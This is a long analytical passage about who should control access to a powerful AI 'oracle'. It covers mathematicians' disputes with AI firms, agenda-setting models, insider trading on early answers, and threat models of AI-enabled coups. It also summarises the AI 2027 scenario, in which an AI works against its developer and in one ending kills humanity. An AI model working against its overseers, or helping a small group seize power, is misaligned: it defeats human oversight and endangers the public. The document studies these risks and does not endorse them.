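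The company defended further testing by saying that it had to evaluate its internal models to build better tools for scientists. It also said that it was working to release the model responsibly. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) rightly treats this as a refusal of AGMAI's request. The defence has some merit, because a developer has to test a model before releasing it, and once a model can solve the known problems, only unsolved ones show how much further it can go. But testing doesn't obviously require 4,000 problems chosen by the company. Mathematicians could nominate a smaller set that they were willing to give up.

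First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on research-level problems, required access and transparency from any company that wanted to take part in its second round, according to Scientific American. This is a modest form of abstention that outsiders can enforce because they own the test. A company can still put other problems to its model in private.

### The access on offer

The companies also offered money and access. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which committed $5 million. Anthropic's share included computing power and access to Claude, and OpenAI also promised models and computing for researchers the foundation supports. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the foundation will manage the awards,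 partly through an open call. This is close to what AGMAI had recommended, because the companies supply money but don't choose who receives it.

OpenAI had already offered wider access in the summer, through a scheme to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of its models by the end of 2027, beginning with 10,000. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, participants would come from "select academic institutions", and each could invite four colleagues. They would get GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so they could not use the scheme to repeat results from the unreleased model. An earlier Anthropic programme gave selected researchers up to $20,000 a month in credits. Applicants had to pass a biosecurity review, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* notes that people in several countries, including China, Russia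 and Iran, could not apply.

These offers widen access considerably, but the companies still decide which model to share and, in the schemes they run themselves, who may use it. Many of the mathematicians who met in London at the end of October found that unsatisfactory.

### The Royal Society meeting

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, convened the meeting in a hurry for 29 October. More than 300 people came in person and 700 joined online. Jon Keating, an Oxford professor who helped organise it, recalled that mathematicians had felt almost besieged.

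Three days earlier, OpenAI had given them a new grievance by announcing a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, but keeping the 1,147-page proof private. A "shepherding committee" of five physicists would decide what to do with the proof, and they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). For a time, five outsiders controlled who could read one of the most important answers an AI had produced. Their caution is understandable, but critics at the meeting thought such secrecy made needless errors more likely.

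Supporters of wide access had a recent example in their favour. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match the computer-checked proof that accompanied it. Hansen thought the checked proof was still a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different solutions. Outsiders could discover the mismatch only because they had both the paper and the proof.

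Martin Bridson extended the argument beyond single papers with his comparison to CERN, asking why companies should decide who gets access at all, and by what criteria. Infobae reported that he feared knowledge would eventually end up behind paywalls, and people would have to pay for a chatbot to understand research. He accepted that intellectual property deserves protection and that some secrets are legitimate, such as a technique for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce, but he found it deeply objectionable that private entities might own fundamental knowledge.

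Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply to use the models, and that most countries were in the same position. Romania belongs to the European Union and NATO, so hostility to the United States is unlikely to explain its exclusion. Her example suggests that the number of accounts is a poor measure of wide access. A company could admit 100,000 researchers and still exclude most of the world's governments, universities and hospitals, the parties that would have to check one another.

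Hairer thought that openly available models did not solve the problem, because they could not compete with the most advanced ones. He feared that two American companies would come to control a main tool of research. A month before, Tao had made a related complaint to The Observer that Anthropic was paying mathematicians to write up its models' solutions and so was choosing who wrote the papers. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies.

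### Access for people who would do harm

The main objection to sharing an oracle widely is still Bostrom's, that a terrorist could ask it for the best way to destroy the world. The objection applies even when mathematicians request access, because a company may be unable to share a model's mathematical ability without sharing its other abilities. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president that AI systems this strong in mathematics were very likely to be comparably strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the time Times Higher Education published *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. The signatories inferred danger in fields outside their own and reported no tests in those fields, but a cautious developer could not dismiss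 the inference.

The risk that someone attempts mass harm grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one user attempts it that year is about 1 in 100,000 with ten users and nearly 1 in 10 with 100,000 users.

Supporters of sharing can reply that wide access need not be anonymous or unlimited. Universities could vouch for their staff, and the model could refuse to discuss pathogens with a number theorist. Bridson's position is compatible with this, since he objected to companies setting the criteria and accepted that some knowledge should stay secret. But someone must then decide what the model refuses and check users' identities, so access would still be controlled, though many more people would have it.

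A bolder reply is that defenders would have the oracle too. This is plausible for attacks that exploit weaknesses the victims can fix in time. If a criminal asks for a flaw in a bank's software, the bank can ask for the same flaw and fix it, provided it has enough staff. The reply is much less plausible for a new pathogen, which could spread while doctors were still testing and manufacturing the vaccine the oracle had described. The case for wide access therefore depends heavily on how many of the oracle's hazardous answers would favour the attacker, which nobody knows in advance.

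Abstention avoids the problem because nobody can gain power from an oracle that nobody uses. But if the oracle is too dangerous to share, the condition for using it may never be met, and the world would go without its medical answers as well as its weapons. Abstention also works only if every developer complies. A company that secretly kept using its oracle would have exclusive access, which would be more valuable because its rivals had abstained.

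## How much power comes from choosing the questions

The arguments for sharing an oracle and for leaving it unused both assume that exclusive access would give a few people enormous power. A review body could exercise that power by blocking questions, deciding which ones come to a vote, or keeping the answers to itself. A member who can only block questions has much less power than an official who writes the questions and is the only one who reads the answers.

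### Blocking a question

A veto lets its holder keep things as they are. The holder gains more only if others will make concessions to have it lifted. For example, the US government won extra guardrails by blocking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had a strong reason to settle while its customers were waiting. Officials did not learn anything from the models or acquire any capability through the block.

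A veto gives its holder more power if they can use it selectively. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules. An official who could do the same with queries might help one drug company and hold up another. But the official could choose only among questions that others had thought of and submitted.

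### Drafting the question

The person who drafts the questions can get much more. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to the voters. Voters cannot propose another figure, and if they reject the official's, they get a fallback that the law fixes, perhaps last year's budget or nothing. Each voter has an ideal budget and votes yes if the proposal is at least as good as the fallback.

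Suppose voters judge a budget only by its distance from their ideal. The fallback is 0, the official's ideal is 10, and the ideal of the deciding voter, whose support completes a majority, is 4. A budget of 8 is as far from this voter's ideal as the fallback is, so the voter will accept anything up to 8. The official proposes 8 and wins. If anyone could make a counter-proposal, 4 would beat every other figure. Control of the proposal has therefore moved the result two-thirds of the way from the deciding voter's ideal to the official's.

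The official does better when the fallback is worse. With a fallback of 2, the voter accepts at most 6, and with a fallback of 4, the official can't get more than 4. If the fallback were -2, because things would get worse without action, the voter would accept 10 and the official would get everything.

On a review body, the official's counterpart is whoever drafts the queries put to a vote, perhaps a chair, a secretariat or the developer's staff. Suppose a new virus is spreading. The scale now measures how much detail about the virus a query requests, with 0 meaning that no query is asked. The deciding member wants 4, enough for a vaccine. The drafter works with a defence ministry and wants 10, which would include ways to make the virus spread faster. The drafter submits one query at 8, which members must approve or refuse as a whole. The deciding member finds it alarming, but no worse than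 having no vaccine, and votes yes. An oracle makes this pressure unusually strong, because refusing a query can mean going without a cure.

The drafter's power depends on the voting rule. If nine of ten members must agree, the drafter needs the vote of the second most reluctant member. If that member's ideal is 2, the drafter can get no more than 4. Under simple majority rule, letting any member propose a rival wording for a vote would also bring the result back to 4.

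By the same arithmetic, a veto gains its holder little. If a member whose ideal is 1 has a veto, the drafter can get no more than 2, which that member likes exactly as much as asking nothing. The veto prevents an 8, which is well worth doing, but it leaves the member no closer to 1 than asking nothing would.

Reviewers would rarely know where a query lies on such a scale, because nobody knows in advance what the oracle will answer. Lupia (1992) showed that in referendums, under some conditions, any uncertainty among voters leaves them to choose between the status quo and exactly what a lone proposer wants. The drafter could then insist on 10, and the members could only accept or reject it.

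A drafter who can return with new proposals may not even need a bad fallback. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. One of its examples has four policies, which could be four rules on access to an oracle. Three members rank them as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
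|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Z is the current rule, and the drafter, who has no vote, wants W. The drafter first proposes Y, which passes because members 2 and 3 prefer it to Z. The drafter then proposes X, which beats Y with the votes of members 1 and 2, and finally W, which beats X with the votes of members 1 and 3. W becomes the rule, although all three members prefer Z.

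Ali and colleagues proved that the outcome is the same even if members foresee every later vote. If members refuse Y in the first round, the drafter can still use the remaining two rounds to move them from Z to Y and then to X. Members 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y, knowing that it leads to W.

The proposer has less power if individual members hold vetoes, or if members can reopen the matter without limit. A proposer therefore gains by finding an excuse for a deadline, which would be easy in an emergency. The result also requires the members' disagreements to be varied enough. In the standard model, they almost always are when policies differ along three or more dimensions, but usually are not when policies differ along only one or two. Queries differ in topic, detail, timing and who receives the answer, so a review body would probably meet this condition.

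These results are mathematical and concern idealised voters. The evidence from real institutions is thinner, but it points the same way. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on its spending in 1916, but had no results to report. Ali and colleagues cite later work by Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Fouirnaies's finding suggests that donors think control of the agenda is worth paying for.

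### Keeping the answers

If everyone received the answers at once, whoever drafts the questions could steer what the world learned but would know nothing from the answers that others didn't. People who keep the answers to themselves have that advantage and could trade on it, but the most serious claim is that a small group could use it to take over a state.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems, all of which help people seize power. They think the danger comes when only a few people have such an AI. If everyone had one, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country because others could keep that group in check.

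A small group using AI to seize power would need less help than earlier plotters did. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or talk to a journalist. AI could develop weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, and robots could eventually replace the soldiers. The group would not need a whole army either, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

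The paper then explains how an early lead could grow. Rising costs leave fewer companies able to compete. Once AI can do AI research, the first company to automate that research may get further ahead. It could extend its lead by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for security reasons.

Access would narrow inside the leading project too. The project would withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most staff, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted use to be more productive, and a head of state could demand it on national security grounds. As AI replaced the human researchers, fewer people would need access, and those who still had it could hide how capable the system was. The argument relies on precedents and invented scenarios. It could not be tested because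 it concerns AI much more advanced than any that existed when it was written.

Most of the argument applies to an oracle, but the part about helpers applies only partly. An oracle could replace the plotters' strategists, engineers and programmers but not their soldiers, because it only answers questions. A review body that reads every query would also limit how much work the oracle does. Forethought imagines a company running millions of AI copies around the clock, whereas a panel might get through twenty queries a day. However, one answer can be as long as Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a plotter could ask for an equally long program that acts by itself once somebody runs it.

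### The committee in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a small group in this position is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a team of forecasters published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the leaders of an invented American company, OpenBrain, share control of its AIs with government officials through an Oversight Committee. Unlike oracles, these AIs act in the world, but they also give advice, and the committee has to decide who may ask for it.

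In October 2027 the committee considers evidence that OpenBrain's best AI is working against the company, and votes 6–4 to slow down. If two members had voted the other way, the story would have followed its other ending, in which AI kills all humans.

The committee later expands to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, one of whom is the President. Its members worry that a colleague might use superhuman advice to plot against the rest, so they let all members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of all conversations with the models.

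This rule matters most before the 2028 presidential election. The AI could be the world's best campaign adviser, and the committee includes the President and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. The shared logs prevent anyone from getting campaign advice in secret. Partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press, the committee agrees to give both major parties the same access, and the Vice President still wins.

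The forecasters do not offer this as a safe design. They think such a committee would eventually have to surrender its power or use it to subvert democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. If the members split, those who favoured democracy could alert Congress, which might take a share of control. Ambitious members could instead purge their opponents or buy them off, and the AI could tell them which strategies were least likely to fail. The team's later post *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) calls the committee's extreme consolidation of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending.

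AI 2027 is a story, so it can show only what its writers thought plausible, but it is still useful for finding weak points. Its shared logs work because the committee members support different candidates and fear exposure. A committee appointed by one faction could have the same logs but no member who wanted to report what was in them.

### Whether Mythos changed the picture

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a year after these forecasts, and people who follow the subject began to discuss whether part of the danger had arrived early. One route to a coup that Forethought describes is hacking a country's autonomous weapons to disable some and take control of others. A model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself makes this more plausible, because a few people could do work that used to need a large team of specialists. If they could disrupt the right systems at a decisive moment,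 they would not have to defeat an army.

Mythos supplied only part of what that route requires, because the armed forces would also have to depend heavily on autonomous weapons. Project Glasswing reduced what an attacker could gain, but it left Anthropic to decide whom to protect.

People also disagreed about whether Mythos was a single jump. If Anthropic had simply trained it with an unusual amount of computing power, progress might soon return to its earlier pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump, but he thought Anthropic's unreleased models ruled it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

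### From an answer to an effect

An answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it, which is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic claims. Building a new weapon takes a factory, suppliers and workers, and each gives outsiders a chance to notice. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval. Even in AI 2027, where superhuman AIs design the robots, physical production is the bottleneck. Converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, but a small group could hardly do that in secret.

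This objection is much weaker when the answer can be used as it is. Working attack code needs only a computer and someone willing to run it, and a campaign strategy needs only a candidate, who will usually want it. An oracle would therefore give its controllers power soonest in hacking, politics and finance, and more slowly in anything that they have to build. A review body that worried only about physical weapons would miss the areas where power comes soonest.

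### How far ahead the leaders are

Exclusive access lasts only until a rival builds something as good. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a clear lead over its American competitors, but at the start of 2026 AI Futures, which wrote that scenario, saw several companies contending for first place. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, puts two rivals only one month behind. Freely downloadable models have also stayed within Epoch AI's range of three to seven months behind the leading models, and Kimi K3, released less than six weeks after Fable 5, largely caught up with it.

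Comparisons between released models leave out what companies have in-house. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

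The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, covered in METR's report, that finished training between July and October. The oldest was therefore at least three months old when METR published the report on 5 November. Anyone who controlled access to such a model could have had a lead over the public that would not appear in a comparison of released models.

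METR also estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which is evidence against it being just a temporary jump from spending more on compute.

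The exact figure depends on the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

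METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The models are improving only about twice as fast as before, so either something else is holding the work back or the staff are overestimating their gains. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but it was not confident about this.

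When progress speeds up, a lead of the same length represents more progress. Suppose a rival is three months behind and speeds up in the same way when it reaches the same level. It stays three months behind, but if the pace has doubled, those three months contain six months of progress at the old pace. Across the range of speedups METR considers plausible, they contain about four to nine months. In AI 2027, where the leading AI eventually makes a year's algorithmic progress every week, a three-month lead would represent thirteen years of such progress at the old pace.

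The lead in months grows only if the front-runner has an advantage that the follower won't gain by reaching the same level, such as more money for chips. Revenue pays for computing power, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. Theft and published research help followers catch up. Kimi K3 suggests that followers are not yet being left behind, at least among public models.

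A slowdown would make leads less valuable without anyone having to share a model. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July essay that called for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. The essay proposed that development take perhaps a decade instead of a year. If the same progress were spread evenly over ten years, a three-month lead would be worth a tenth as much.

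### What would settle it

The size of the leaders' advantage should be the easiest part to measure. An outside evaluator could record when each leading company's best internal model reached a given level, then publish the dates. METR's assessment did not do this, because it compared Anthropic mainly with its own past. Anthropic also had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. A list of dates would reveal much less about how a company reached that level.

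Measuring how much advantage a lead gives would be harder. Researchers could give some teams an unreleased model and others the best public one, then have them attack and defend a test network, plan rival campaigns or negotiate with one another. Repeating this with leads of one, three and six months would show whether a lead of a few months usually decides who wins. If it rarely does, the exclusive-access argument would be much weaker for leads of the present size, though it might still hold for a superintelligent oracle.

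An inexpensive experiment could test the effect of agenda-setting. Experimenters could ask the members of many mock review panels what they want, then let only the chair draft queries on half the panels and let any member propose them on the rest. If the panels with chair-drafted queries approved ones much closer to what the chair wanted, that would support the 1978 model for this kind of body. Experimenters could also vary how bad it would be to get no answer, since the model predicts that chairs gain most when members would be worst off without one.

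## Profiting from answers before others see them

Few members of a review body could use an oracle's answer to take over a state, but almost any of them could make money from one with just a brokerage account and a few days' notice. The evidence on this kind of abuse comes from settings without an oracle, but it is unusually good because officials, soldiers and employees often see valuable information early, and researchers can check how prices moved before the public heard.

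### From a forecast to a profit

Suppose the heart-drug trial is days away from reporting its results and the manufacturer's shares cost $100 each. A reviewer reads the oracle's answer, a 4 percent chance of success, and sells the shares short. The reviewer borrows 10,000 shares, promising to return the same number later, and sells them for $1 million. The trial fails and the price drops to $60. The reviewer buys 10,000 shares for $600,000, returns them and keeps $400,000, less the cost of borrowing. Whoever bought the borrowed shares at $100 and still holds them has lost $400,000.

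If success had raised the price to $150, the reviewer would have lost $500,000, but the expected gain under the oracle's probabilities was still $364,000. The gain depends on how far the answer differs from what traders already believe. If the price will soon be either $60 or $150, a price of $100 implies that traders put the chance of success at about 44 percent. An answer of 44 percent would therefore have been worth nothing to the reviewer. Early access is most profitable when the answer is a surprise, which is also when the public has the most to learn from it.

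Foreknowledge can be profitable without any trade in shares. Suppose a health ministry is negotiating a long contract with a company that makes a competing heart drug. The company will accept a low price because it fears the new drug. An official who knows that the new drug will fail can sign before the company finds out. Or suppose a larger firm is about to buy the manufacturer's 50 million shares at $100 each. A warning that they will soon be worth $60 would save the firm $2 billion, and the reviewer who gave the warning might ask only for a good job two years later.

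### Secret decisions and share prices

*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) tests whether top-secret decisions leaked into markets during the Cold War. It covers five countries where the CIA tried to overthrow a government that had seized foreign companies' property: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. The companies would get their property back if the coup succeeded, so a secret decision to go ahead was good news for any shareholder who heard about it.

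The three economists used declassified documents to find the dates of 22 decisions that made a coup more or less likely, such as a president's approval. They measured how far each company's shares moved in the following days, after allowing for changes in the wider market. Shares in a company that had lost all its assets would have risen by an average of 9.4 percent in four days (standard error 2.7 points) and by more than 13 percent in sixteen days. The real companies had much less at stake, and their shares rose by an average of about 1.6 percent over four days.

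The effect is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it disappeared when the economists moved the dates by between 5 and 40 days in either direction. When planners called a coup off, the shares of a fully exposed company fell by 11.7 percent. There was no effect for Cuba, perhaps because newspapers had already reported so much about the planned invasion, or because traders expected it to fail. The sample is small, however, and Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders. News could have travelled through Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations and had been a director of United Fruit, whose land Guatemala had seized, but his connection to the company does not prove that it did.

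In the four countries where the coups succeeded, the secret decisions accounted for roughly three times as much of the share-price gain as the coups themselves, so most of the gain came before the public knew there was anything to trade on. The trading also weakened the secrecy it depended on, because anyone watching United Fruit's shares closely had a hint of what the CIA was planning. Heavy short-selling of a drug company's shares could likewise reveal an answer that a review body had decided to withhold.

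### What happened when Britain ended early access

Official statistics come out every month, so researchers have far more data for studying leaks of them. Britain's Office for National Statistics used to show some of its figures to ministers and their advisers a day early so they could prepare comments. In 2006, about ten people had early access to the figures for gross domestic product, and by 2015 around 50 did. For some other statistics, the number passed 100. The office ended the practice on 1 July 2017, with rare exceptions.

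Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, examined the price of the pound against the dollar from 2012 to 2019. Before the change, the pound tended to start moving in the right direction about 30 minutes before the release of figures for consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production. This early drift made up about 42 percent of the total price move. After the change, the drift before the affected announcements shrank by about 94 percent, and the reaction at release grew by 32 percent. Even before the change, the pound had not drifted ahead of two business surveys from a private firm, which officials had never seen early.

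This is the best evidence available on any remedy for front-running, because a real rule changed on a known date. But the period after the change contains only about 30 releases of each statistic, and nobody caught a leaker. Some traders may have been good at forecasting, but there is no obvious reason they would have lost that skill in July 2017.

Kurov and colleagues describe an earlier American study that found drift before nine of the 20 announcements that moved US stock and bond markets between 2008 and 2014. The drift was stronger where release procedures were less secure. They themselves found none in the pound-dollar market before American announcements, so the size of the problem seems to vary with the market and the period.

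The length of the list matters because it takes only one person to leak a figure. Suppose each person with early access has a 1 percent chance of leaking a given figure, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 39 percent with 50 people on the list and about 5 percent with five. A review body that circulated its answers to every member's staff would repeat the mistake that Britain corrected.

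### Members of Congress and their leaders

Members of the US Congress also learn things early, but the average member does not seem to profit from it. In *Capitol Losses*, Eggers and Hainmueller disputed two well-known studies that had found unusually good timing in members' trades. Their own analysis of 2004 to 2008 found mediocre results. In *Capital in the Capitol*, Chen and Sacerdote (2026) collected the trades of all members and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023 and found that, on average, these portfolios matched the market at best. Members tended to follow professional recommendations and the mood of small investors, as people without inside knowledge do.

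*"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compares the stock returns of members of Congress who rose to posts such as Speaker or party whip with those of similar members who did not. The two groups did about equally well before the promotions, but afterwards the leaders beat their counterparts by 47 percentage points a year. The exact figure deserves little trust because it rests on only 20 people who traded both before and after promotion. The pattern in the trades is more persuasive. Wei and Zhou's summary of their work, *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025), reports that leaders' purchases and sales anticipated news that a company's executives would have known in advance, but not outside shocks such as lawsuits.

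These findings can all be true, because 20 leaders barely affect an average over hundreds of members. For the same reason, an audit of a review body that measured only the average member's gains could miss a chair who profits from seeing answers early.

Leaders also did better when their party controlled the chamber, and the companies whose shares they bought went on to win more government contracts. Some of the profit may therefore have come from influencing events instead of foreseeing them. Someone who drafts queries for an oracle could similarly buy shares in a small company and then propose a question whose answer would probably help it. They would profit without seeing the answer early, so a rule that applied only after the oracle replied would come too late.

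### The OpenAI dismissal and later cases

Prediction markets have made it much easier to profit from a secret. They sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a person who knows the date of a product launch or a military raid can bet on that date.

In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee who, it said, had used its confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, which company policy forbade. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which drew on reporting by Wired, the financial-data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. The bets concerned the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and other products. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no earlier activity, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement, bet a total of $309,486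 on the launch date.

The analysis identified patterns rather than people, so some of the 60 accounts may have belonged to lucky outsiders. The secrets were ordinary corporate ones, not answers from a model. Still, the case shows that staff at a leading AI company could profit from what they knew, and that a written policy did not stop at least one of them from doing so.

Prosecutors brought a larger case in May against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. They allege that he bet on which people would top Google's list of the year's most popular searches while he had access to the unpublished data. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* puts his bets at about $2.7 million and his profit at about $1.2 million. Google said he found the data with a tool available to all employees, according to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search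 data*. If the allegation is true, early access can be worth over a million dollars even for data that few people would think to guard.

The most serious case concerns Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors say he placed 13 bets totalling about $33,000 in the week before the raid and made $409,881, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). Shorting $33,000 of the drug company's shares in the earlier example would have earned about $13,000. Van Dyke, who had signed confidentiality agreements, pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 7 December.

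According to prosecutors quoted in The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*, his lawyers planned to argue that such trading was common and that soldiers did not widely regard it as improper. A defendant has an obvious reason to say this, but Digi24's *Un militar este judecat la New York pentru pariuri ilegale* mentions several accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on the date of American strikes on Iran hours before they began.

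The markets tightened their rules during the year. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Kalshi, another large prediction market, began in March to block politicians and athletes from some markets in advance. Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and betting by anyone able to influence the result. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had earlier praised the incentive Polymarket gave people "to divulge information to the market". An insider's bets do move the price towards the truth, but they give the public only a hint, and other traders pay for it. A review body could give everyone much more information for free by publishing the answer itself.

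### What American law covers

The law is clearest about people who betray a confidence. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, insider trading under US securities law requires buying or selling securities on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with a guilty state of mind. Information is material if it would matter to investors. The briefing adds that no reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model.

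A reviewer who promised to keep the drug forecast secret and then shorted the shares would probably be liable. The reviewer could argue that the oracle worked only from published chemistry and earlier trials, and cite the mosaic theory, under which analysts may lawfully draw conclusions from public facts and from nonpublic details too minor to be material. The better argument seems to be that the reviewer did no analysis and simply took a confidential conclusion, but no court has ruled on it.

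The argument is much harder to answer when the trader owes nobody a duty. A hedge fund that pays for access, asks about the drug and trades on the reply looks like any other investor with good software, and so does the company that owns the oracle. If the company trades on answers that its machine worked out from public data, it is hard to say whose trust it has betrayed. The underlying problem, described in another article on Mondaq, is that a model can produce the equivalent of inside knowledge without taking in inside information. The law might therefore punish an engineer for making $400,000 from an answer but allow the engineer's employer to make far more from it.

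The law also generally requires a purchase or sale, so a reviewer who planned to buy 10,000 shares and drops the plan after seeing an answer saves $400,000 without breaking it. Trading in a different company's shares may be legally riskier. Matthew Panuwat, who worked for a small drug company, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it and bought options in a similar company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) won its case against him. A reviewer who bought shares in the rival heart-drug company could face the same charge, although one case does not settle how far this kind of liability extends.

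A government body would come under additional rules. Commodities law forbids federal employees and agents to trade on nonpublic information they get through their positions, and forbids anyone to misappropriate federal information and trade on it (Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). On 26 October Judge Margaret Garnett allowed all the charges against Van Dyke to go to trial. She left open whether his bets were "swaps", the kind of contract that commodities law covers. His lawyers say they were plain gambling. At an earlier hearing, Garnett said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information, and the swap was "just part of it" (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026).

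Fraud charges raise a further difficulty because the stolen information has to count as property. Garnett held that military plans are property because they have value to the military. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) contrasts this with a 2022 appeal court decision that advance word of Medicare and Medicaid payment rates was not property because it was regulatory. If a government panel held an oracle's forecast of a harvest or an epidemic, a court could rule either way on whether the forecast was property.

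Lawmakers could close much of the gap by copying a duty that already binds brokers and investment advisers. These firms must have reasonable safeguards against misuse of nonpublic information, and they can breach that duty even if nobody trades on the information. The SEC accused the trading firm Virtu of letting its traders see customers' orders through a shared login, and the case ended with a $2.5 million penalty. A similar duty for anyone who runs an oracle would make careless control of access an offence in itself. The owner could still trade on its own answers unless the law explicitly banned it.

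### Trading bans, blind trusts and blackout periods

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, and Congress's experience with it is discouraging. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires members to report trades above $1,000 within 30 days or pay a $200 fine, according to ACSH's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*. The reviewer's profit in the example is 2,000 times that fine. Wei and Zhou conclude that disclosure has not removed the leaders' advantage, and suggest either banning members from owning individual shares or having someone independent police their trades.

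A trading ban for a review body would have to be broad, because if it covered only the companies named in a query, members could still trade in suppliers, rivals, currencies or prediction markets. The list of forbidden shares would also leak information, since a secretary who saw a drug company added to it could guess what the panel had just asked. A simpler rule would let members, technicians and their households own only broad funds. An answer about a coming war or a new source of energy could still move the whole market, so the rule should also set the dates when these people may buy and sell.

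In a blind trust, a manager controls a person's investments without telling them what the trust holds. This stops a member from ordering trades through that account. But members remember what they put in, and a chair who transferred a large stake in a drug company may keep favouring it until the manager sells. The trust also does not prevent the chair from trading through a second account or sharing the oracle's answers with a relative.

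A blackout period forbids trading for a fixed time, say from the submission of a query until a day after publication. This works well for an answer the body will publish within days, but poorly for the original drug forecast, which the panel might withhold for two years. With dozens of such answers pending, the blackout would never end, so the members may as well have a permanent ban, which is easier to enforce and doesn't tempt anyone to publish early.

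### Simultaneous release and monitoring

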